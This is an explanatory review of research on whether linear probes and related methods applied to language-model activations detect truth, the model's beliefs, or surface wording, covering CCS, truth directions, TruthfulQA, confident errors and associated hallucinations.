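The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

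CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five language models of the time and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence from one model that CCS was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

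At best, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds what the model believes, so it could help detect statements the model knows are false. It can't detect a false belief the model sincerely holds, because it is trained without labels and would learn the same direction whether the belief was true or false.

CCS may not find even the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations. The losses were very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers they examined, the probes had mostly learned to tell sentences with a "not" from sentences without one, even though CCS has a subtraction step meant to remove that difference. Consistency is also too weak a requirement in principle, because the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

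Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this point in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the confidence loss is also zero, and a probe that counts letters gets a perfect score.

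The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them, so the team also ran experiments. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for CCS and two other label-free methods, and many CCS runs separated the bananas from the sheds perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the text, as the researchers point out.)

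In a third experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It did not include her view of the final text. Almost half of the CCS runs on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla gave the answer that Alice would give, while the other two methods mostly gave the correct one. The researchers expect later methods to have this problem too, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various people believe, and those people's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

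Later work has continued to train without labels. *Does It Know?* added "uncertain" as a third verdict to CCS, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that label-free training can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks. This result is good evidence that such training can bring out abilities models have, but it doesn't show that a particular feature in the activations represents belief.

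### Evidence for a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provides the best early evidence that some probes track more than word association or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. For some kinds of statement, likely text tended to be false. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these.

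Probes generalised better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two sets of statements share no obvious surface feature.

Marks and Tegmark also took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities and added it to a 13-billion-parameter model's activations while the model read a false translation. They then asked the model whether the translation was true. The effect was 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements just like true ones. Subtracting the difference while the model read true statements had an effect of 0.97. But adding and subtracting a direction computed from likely and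 unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because true translations are nearly always likelier than false ones. This experiment is so far weaker evidence against the likelihood reading than the transfer results are.

Marks and Tegmark say that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed". These statements can't separate truth from the model's belief either, because Marks and Tegmark chose ones that the models were very likely to understand.

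One possible explanation of how such a direction forms also suggests that it tracks the model's beliefs rather than the truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a tiny model learns from text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. It first memorises individual facts, then learns to separate true statements from false ones, because identifying the kind of text helps it predict what comes next. A model that had memorised a myth in the first phase would presumably group it with the true statements.

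### One direction or many?

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested whether error probes trained on one of ten tasks work on the others. Most did better than chance, but rarely better than a simple measure of output confidence, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The comparison favoured the probes, because it counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse order as a success. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. The researchers conclude that models have many skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. On this evidence, much of the signal that transfers could be the model's uncertainty.

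*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the answer also depends on which layer is probed and how. Probes were trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested on negated ones. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they worked well.

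The probes failed on harder tasks. One task was to determine whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on it, but a probe trained on the task itself scored 0.82, so the information was there in a different form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. With questions like this in the prompt, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred much better to factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Perhaps the question makes the model compute whether the statement is correct, and the probe detects the answer the model is about to give.

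*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for a general truth direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. The fiction result counts against the idea that the direction simply tracks truth about the real world, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story. The same probes barely beat chance on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specialised directions exist, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general one.

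Whether the model uses the general direction is less clear. When they pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along specialised directions, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones rose slightly on average, but pushing along the general direction lowered it. One possible reason is that the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. They also suggest that the general direction may be just a combination of specialised ones, which is useful for monitoring but which the model doesn't use. In that case, it would fail Harding's second condition.

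The idea of a single direction may also be too simple. Bhandari and colleagues compressed the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model from 2,304 dimensions to 16. Probes then kept about 70% of their above-chance performance on the trivia questions used for training, but no longer did significantly better than chance on questions about obscure subjects.

Even a perfectly general truth direction would not solve the clock tower problem. Most statements in these experiments are clear facts that the models have probably learned correctly, and on those, truth and belief agree. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

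## Do probes catch popular misconceptions and other errors stated with confidence?

Researchers can study confident errors by keeping only a model's most confident answers. Some of these will be wrong, and the model's confidence does little to show which. The researchers then test whether a probe ranks true answers above false ones better than that confidence does.

Suppose a model gives the shaving myth a 95% chance of being true, "Paris is in France" 90%, a claim about the bakery's closing time 55%, and "The sky is green" 3%. We drop the bakery claim because the model is unsure of it. The model's confidence ranks the Paris claim, the only true one left, above the sky claim but below the myth, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that scores the Paris claim as more likely to be true than the other two has an AUROC of 1.0, so its advantage is +0.5.

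How confident an answer sounds is an unreliable guide to how certain the model is. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found only a moderate correlation between how doubtful models sound and how uncertain they are. In one of their examples, a model asked for England's 29th largest city answers "It's Bournemouth!" even though its semantic entropy is high. Many errors that sound confident are therefore uncertain guesses. The studies below measure confidence by the model's output probabilities or by agreement between repeated answers.

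Early work found few confident contradictions between probes and outputs. Probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, which some researchers took to mean that the models were lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On two sets of questions, the probe and the model were rarely both confident of opposite answers. Usually at least one of them was unsure, and the probe's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did.

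Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. But the models' own answers there were right only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and thought a better one might change the results, especially on CREAK. When they trained GPT2-XL further to answer such questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe on CREAK and on science questions. So a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers just because the prompt was poor.

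### The most confident half

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ran the confident-answer test on 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. One of their five datasets was TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Gorbett and colleagues paired each question with a right and a wrong answer and asked the models whether each answer was true. They took the probability of "Yes" as the model's verdict and kept the half of the items on which that probability was furthest from 50%.

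They compared this verdict with two linear probes: an ordinary logistic probe and a mean-difference probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. The table shows each probe's median advantage in AUROC over the model's own confidence.

| Dataset | Task | Confident answers that were wrong | Mean-difference probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Judge answers about misconceptions | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
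| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth | Judge simple factual statements | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both probes beat the model's confidence for all 15 models. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that the advantage is small on other datasets because the models are usually right when confident, which leaves little for a probe to add. This can't fully explain the small advantage on RTE, where the models were also often confidently wrong. However, RTE has only 277 items, which is very little data for training a probe.

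Some of the "confident errors" may not be the answers the models would normally give. For Gemma4-31B, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.45 higher than that of the model's own confidence on simple statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the model's confidence scored at most 0.55, barely better than guessing. Yet a model of that size has surely learned where most cities are. The researchers tested the models without chat formatting or step-by-step reasoning, so the one-word verdict was probably a poor measure of what the model would normally answer. The models also tended to answer "Yes" too readily. A model that always answered "Yes" would be wrong on half of the TruthfulQA items even if it had absorbed none of the misconceptions.

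Llama-8B and Olmo3-7B provide a fairer test because they handled the simple statements well. With these models, the logistic probe gained at most 0.02 on those statements but 0.25 and 0.35 on TruthfulQA. Poorly elicited answers therefore don't explain all of the probe's advantage.

The advantage shrinks in larger Llama models, from 0.25 with 8 billion parameters to 0.12 with 70 billion and 0.06 with 405 billion. The larger models may assign low confidence to most of the myths, so that their confidence already ranks the answers well. Or they may internally represent the myths they still get wrong as true, so that the probe can't detect those errors. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

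### Where uncertainty fails

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared probes with measures of uncertainty on TruthfulQA. They gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, each question followed by a right or a wrong answer, and trained probes on the activation at the last token. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.58, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92 (0.80 to 0.97 in the paper's main results). The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.61 with five samples, so the models were hardly more uncertain when wrong.

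Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether given answers were right and used the probability of "Yes" as the model's own assessment. On TruthfulQA, this assessment scored 0.48, while a simple detector based on average activations scored 0.93. The gap nearly disappeared on science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, where the model's assessment scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the detector scored 0.91 to 0.97.

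Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA. *Semantic Entropy Probes* found that, on ordinary trivia, such probes do about as well as probes trained on correctness. So when a probe trained on correctness succeeds on TruthfulQA, it must be using something other than the uncertainty that semantic entropy measures. But it could be using some feature of TruthfulQA's questions and answers other than whether the answers are true.

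### Truth, fame or wording

According to a popular myth, swallowing watermelon seeds makes a watermelon grow in your stomach. In fact, the seeds pass through you. A probe could tell these two claims apart because the model represents which one is true, but also because the first is a famous myth or is more dramatic. If right answers in TruthfulQA tend to be duller or more careful than wrong ones, a probe can learn to recognise that style.

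Results from GPT-2, the smallest model in Cho and colleagues' study, suggest that detectors may be responding to wording. GPT-2 dates from 2019, has 124 million parameters and has learned relatively few facts. A detector on its activations scored 0.77 on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because they mislead people, but only 0.63 on science questions and 0.61 on common-sense questions. A detector that relied on GPT-2's knowledge would be unlikely to do better on the misleading questions. On HaluEval, another collection of right and hallucinated answers, a detector on GPT-2's activations scored 0.98, which can hardly reflect what the model knows.

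Cho and colleagues checked for some simple cues. Answer length alone scored only 0.54. They also added openings such as "To be precise" to the answers. A probe trained on the original answers still scored 0.93 on new questions whose answers had these openings, which shows that it doesn't depend on how an answer starts. But the rest of each answer stayed the same, including any telltale wording.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly. Their average AUROC on science, common-sense and fact-checking questions was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models that had been trained to act as assistants (instruction training). So these models' activations contain a signal of correctness that several datasets share, but a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone mostly learns something else. Transfer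 to TruthfulQA may be no better. Gorbett and colleagues used four other datasets to train a detector of errors that two models share, and it barely beat random review on TruthfulQA.

Bhandari and colleagues label each answer by adding "True" or "False" after it, which would stop a probe from relying on dramatic wording alone. But they didn't test this on TruthfulQA or on confident answers separately, so their results don't show how much of the TruthfulQA result depends on wording. Their probes also often need the added word. Without it, the small neural network trained on Gemma still scored 0.70 at the end of the answer, but the ones trained on Llama and Qwen did not do significantly better than chance.

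### Myths that a model repeats without believing them

A model might repeat a famous myth because people often say it, even though it has also learned the correction. A probe that distinguishes true from false answers on TruthfulQA may therefore be detecting this contradiction rather than a false belief.

A model may repeat a myth even though it has learned the correction. Researchers could test for this by asking the model to fact-check an article that repeats the myth, or to list misconceptions about the topic, such as hair, and checking whether it corrects the myth. To evaluate the probe on myths that the model believes, they could then compute its AUROC for only the myths that the model never corrects.

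Neither Gorbett and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues sorted the questions this way, and the overall score can hide the difference. Suppose a model has learned the correction to 80% of the myths it repeats and believes the other 20%. By the mixture rule, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the first group and 0.5 on the second would have an overall AUROC of 0.86.

Several results suggest that models have learned many of the corrections. Gorbett and colleagues tested three models both before and after instruction training. On TruthfulQA, the logistic probe's advantage fell from 0.30 to 0.12 for Llama-70B, from 0.38 to 0.25 for Llama-8B and from 0.38 to 0.32 for Qwen3-8B. Instruction training mostly changes how a model responds and adds few facts, so the earlier versions may have represented corrections that they didn't use in their answers. (The training also makes models better at answering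 yes-or-no questions, which could narrow the gap too.)

Cho and colleagues' results for CCS, which searches for a model's beliefs without using truth labels, point the same way. On TruthfulQA, CCS scored 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for Qwen2-7B, while semantic entropy scored 0.55 and 0.58. For GPT-2, CCS scored only 0.54, although a probe trained with labels reached 0.80. CCS can therefore find most of the difference between right and wrong answers in the two larger models, as we would expect if they had learned the corrections. In GPT-2, a probe seems to need labels to find that difference. This evidence is tentative because CCS can also pick up a consistent difference in style.

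Cho and colleagues also pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. Its error rate was 56% without any push, 52% with the strongest push towards "true" and 61% with the strongest push towards "false". Pushing along random directions had almost no effect. The model could evidently correct some of its errors, but most remained. The grading counted words shared with the reference answers, so a change of style might explain some of the improvement.

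### Supplied answers and the model's own

In both TruthfulQA studies, the models mostly read answers that someone else wrote. Many of the wrong answers are ones the model would never have given, so a probe can do well by detecting a conflict between the text and the model's beliefs. There is no such conflict when a model writes a false answer that it believes.

Cho and colleagues tested their detector on multiple-choice common-sense questions. It scored 0.96 on answers supplied to Qwen2-7B, but only 0.69 on answers the model chose itself. They tried to repeat the comparison on 300 TruthfulQA questions with free-form answers, but reported no score because their two automatic graders disagreed too often.

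Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar contrast in arithmetic. They planted a wrong result in an earlier step of a problem and let the model continue. Probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but were close to chance at predicting which of these problems the model would get wrong. Recognising an error in the text is clearly different from predicting that the model will make one. However, Goel and colleagues trained the probes only to detect planted errors, so a probe trained on the final outcomes might predict them better.

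### Confident errors in financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* avoids several of these problems. It tests models on their own answers to questions about company filings, such as how much a figure changed between two years. The questions don't involve famous myths, and a program can check the numerical answers. On FinQA, the larger of its two datasets, between 15% and 23% of the answers that a model repeated in all eight resamples were wrong.

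The table compares the AUROC of four ways to find these errors, using only confident answers. The confidence measures are token probabilities and the model's judgment of whether its answer is true.

| Model | Best single confidence measure | Confidence measures combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
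| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probes beat the confidence measures for all three models, even when a classifier trained on the same labels combined those measures. This is good evidence that activations can help identify errors that a model makes consistently. But part of the signal comes from surface features of the text. In a smaller pilot that included unsure answers, a probe on an untrained network with random weights still scored 0.63.

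The probe that reads activations before the model starts its answer does nearly as well as the one that reads the answer. It can't be responding to a mistake in the answer, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. It may instead detect the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, just as a probe could learn to flag every belief about folk remedies. Reading the answer adds almost nothing for Llama and about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma, where the gain might come from signs of the particular mistake.

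In the largest group of these errors, the model found the right numbers but calculated the wrong result, so many of the errors aren't false beliefs about the world. A model that always subtracts the later year from the earlier one will give the same wrong answer eight times even if it has no false belief about the company. The probe's advantage over the combined confidence measures was greatest on these calculation errors and on answers with the wrong sign, where it scored 0.70 to 0.81 and they scored 0.47 to 0.61. Its advantage was smaller when the model had left out a number it needed, for example because it had read the wrong line or year.

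The results were less clear on the other dataset, TAT-QA, which had only 44 to 74 confident errors per model. The probes were ahead by 0.06 to 0.12, but for two of the three models the margin of error included zero. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC and usually did worse than the model's own confidence measures.

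## What happens when a strong false association leads the model astray?

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears near "Chicago" in so much text that a model asked for his birthplace may answer "Chicago". The same association gives a true answer when the model is asked where he taught law. A probe that detects whether the model is using something it has learned about Obama would score both answers the same. It would give a different score to an invented birthplace for an obscure person the model has learned nothing about.

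*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Obama example to argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. (The paper's example of a true answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) The paper calls a false answer an associated hallucination if it depends on what the model has learned about the subject of the question, and an unassociated hallucination if it doesn't.

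### Sorting errors by what they depend on

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They left out birthplaces because a model can correctly name a city, a region or a country. They turned each fact into a prompt such as "The name of the father of [person] is" and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete it. A program compared each completion with the database, and a larger language model judged those that did not match exactly.

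They then tested how much each false answer depended on the person. Attention is the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Cheang and colleagues ran the prompt again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that the model had to continue "The name of the father of … is" without using the name. This changes the probabilities of the next token from P to Q, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the size of the change:

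JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 0.69 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose "Chicago" has a 90% probability with Obama's name and 10% without it, and one other city gets the rest. The divergence is then 0.37. For an unknown person, "Portland" might have a 40% probability with the name and 30% without it, which gives a divergence below 0.01.

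Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classed false answers above it as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's groups were about the same size as LLaMA's.

The share of errors that are associated depends heavily on how famous the people are. Among people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. A test set full of obscure people therefore produces very few associated errors, but real users probably ask more about famous people.

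### What the probes could separate

Prompts for one kind of fact differ only in the person's name, so the activations at their last token start out very similar. In the middle layers, attention brings in information about the person. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the average cosine similarity between two activations (1 means they point the same way) had fallen to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated errors. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, because little information about the person had arrived.

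Cheang and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.40 for unassociated errors versus correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors versus correct answers. A linear probe may still be able to separate groups that overlap this much, because they only have to differ along one direction. The team therefore trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B, along with the scores of some methods that don't use activations.

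| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All the errors in the best probe's training data were associated ones, so a mismatch between training and test errors can't explain its score of 0.69. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of the associated errors and flagged 32% of the correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged under 8% of the correct answers. That result is less impressive because counting page views, which requires no access to the model, works nearly as well (last row).

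Token probability involves no training, so the mixture rule gives its AUROC on all of LLaMA's errors together as 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49 = 0.80. A reader who saw only this figure could not tell that the method is no better than chance on about one error in six. For the most famous people, the AUROC would fall to about 0.75 if the scores for the two kinds of error stayed the same.

Activations can help sort errors that someone has already identified. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, trained a classifier on hidden states to divide false answers into "overconfident" and "unaware" ones, labeled by how often the model repeats an answer. But a model also repeats true answers that it has learned well, so we can't tell from a sign of confidence in the activations whether an answer is false.

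### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers sometimes train a model to decline questions that it would get wrong, which only works if the model's internal states distinguish those questions from the ones it would get right. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions that it had got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly, so the training didn't help it separate associated errors from correct answers.

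Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%. These were short training runs with small adapters, and more examples might help, but the same amount of training was enough for the unassociated errors.

### How much the threshold decides

Some of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues formed the groups. They count an error as associated only if blocking the name changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer. A change that large usually requires the model to have put most of its probability on a few tokens, so the rule selects errors with a high token probability. The test then compares these errors with all correct answers, including those whose output changes little when the name is blocked, which partly explains the score of about 0.49 for token probability.

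The probes' low scores are harder to explain this way. The selection makes associated errors resemble correct answers in how much they depend on the name, but the activations could still differ in some other way that tracks truth. If they contained a strong and simple truth signal, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each kind should have found much of it.

Associated errors also may not be false beliefs. A model asked for the father of someone called Rossi may guess an Italian first name without having learned anything about the family. Blocking the surname would then change the output a great deal, even though the answer is a guess. The errors were also sorted without checking whether the model gives the right answer when the question is reworded. The study covers only short completions by two fairly small models, neither trained as an assistant.

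### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim and colleagues instead sort errors by how the model behaves when questions are rephrased and when it is allowed to say "I don't know". They also checked whether other researchers separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty. Of 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination, 23 said researchers should do so, but only four said they had done it in their own work. Among 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident error.

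The team then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on trivia and other factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table shows the average results of these seven when the sorting used only instructions that ask for an answer, and when it also used one that allows "I don't know".

| Kind of error | Score, answer only | Missed, answer only | Score, "I don't know" allowed | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
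|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model expresses uncertainty under some wording | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Wrong and confident under every wording | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Correct under some wording | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |

The detectors give their highest scores to errors where the model will express uncertainty if the instructions allow it. These errors are the least dangerous, since a developer can expose many of them by changing the instructions.

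The uncertainty detectors ran only on the original question, so their results are the same in both halves of the table. The share of persistent errors that they miss rises from 34% to 50% because the second sorting removes most of the guesses from that group. The remaining errors are the closest thing in this study to confident false beliefs. The 50% figure is rough, because only 4% of the errors remain in the group and the miss rate varies greatly between methods. The comparison also counts missed errors but not false alarms, so a detector that flags nearly everything would score well.

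Kim and colleagues report one result that favours internal signals. They compared three groups of uncertainty methods, which use the model's stated doubts, the agreement between its answers, or its internal states. The methods that use internal states caught more of the persistent errors than the other two groups. They were also better at catching persistent errors than errors that some rewording fixes.

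This need not conflict with the weak probe results of Cheang and colleagues, because an error can persist under rewording without involving a strong association. A model that has never learned who an obscure person's mother was will get the question wrong however it is worded. Cheang and colleagues would usually class that error as unassociated, the kind their probes detect well. Errors that rewording fixes are more likely to involve subjects the model has learned something about. Both results would make sense if internal states mostly reflect whether the model has learned anything relevant. But the evidence for internal signals is thin, because it comes from four methods, and two of them also use other signals.

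### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A probe has a better chance of detecting a wrong answer when the model has learned the right one, because the model's activations may then contain something that conflicts with the wrong answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues ask a model each question six times and keep only the questions it answers correctly every time. They then put each question into a different prompt, which might tell the model to be truthful, speak in the voice of a hesitant user, or describe two students taking a test. Between 3% and 14% of the answers become wrong. When told to be truthful, for example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

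Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors, while a linear probe did only slightly worse on them. A probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt also lost less than 5 percentage points when tested on another, although the two kinds of prompt mostly led to errors on different questions.

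"High certainty" has a broad meaning here, because the researchers chose the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used a cut-off for Mistral-7B of 50% probability for the answer's first token. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, though, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 90%.

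High-certainty errors also recur across prompts. When Simhi and colleagues compared two prompts for Llama on trivia questions, the two sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, so the problem is not limited to the smallest models.

The probes' success on these errors doesn't contradict the findings on associated errors. Simhi and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answers correctly in another setting. Cheang and colleagues did not check for this, so when the model names the wrong father for a famous person, that may be the only answer it has.

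### A signal for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a plausible source of the difference between associated and unassociated errors. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and researchers can often work out what it responds to by reading the text that activates it.

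The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", but not to the correct names.

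Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost every question in a test set. It also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, which could stop the model from retrieving facts. Strengthening a known-name feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player instead of declining to answer.

A detector based on such features would flag an invented answer about an unknown player but not "Obama was born in Chicago", because Obama is a familiar name whichever city follows. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers and found one that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but the text that activates it suggests that it tracks uncertainty rather than falsehood.

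Later work has weakened the case that models rely on these particular features. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the known-name and unknown-name features separate the two kinds of name, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. They also confirmed that greatly increasing the unknown-name feature makes Gemma 2 2B decline 79% of questions, up from 33%. But this increase takes the feature far beyond its values on ordinary text. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

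In another test, Che and Li asked about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt gave almost the same improvement, but copying only the known-name feature gave none. So the activation contains information that the model uses to recall facts, and this feature is at most a small part of it. A probe can still use the feature as a warning sign of errors, even if the feature doesn't cause them.

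### Why probes look better on misconceptions

Probes often scored above 0.8 on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, while the best probe on LLaMA's associated errors scored 0.69. Both tests involve errors that are hard to detect from the model's confidence, but they differ in almost every other way.

A popular misconception usually has published corrections, which a model that repeats the myth may also have learned. But few articles point out that a particular man is not a particular actor's father. If a probe works by detecting conflict between what the model writes and what it has learned, it should do better on famous myths than on errors about people's families.

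The tests also label different things. In the TruthfulQA studies, the models mostly read supplied answers. Cheang and colleagues instead used the model's own errors and took the activations before the model wrote an answer, and both of these choices tend to lower a probe's score.

Wording is another possible reason. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA may share a style that a probe can learn, but the Wikidata prompts offer far fewer such cues because they use only four templates and change only the name. The studies also selected errors differently. Cheang and colleagues picked errors that resemble correct recall, whereas Cho and colleagues kept all the answers and Gorbett and colleagues kept those that a model judged most confidently.

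Model size probably explains less, since the probe's advantage on TruthfulQA was large even for a Llama model about the size of LLaMA-3-8B.

The financial questions in *Confidently Wrong* are a useful third case because they involve the models' own repeated errors rather than famous myths. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on them, much closer to the result for associated errors than to the best results on TruthfulQA. A score of around 0.7 is therefore more realistic than 0.9 for a model's own confident errors.

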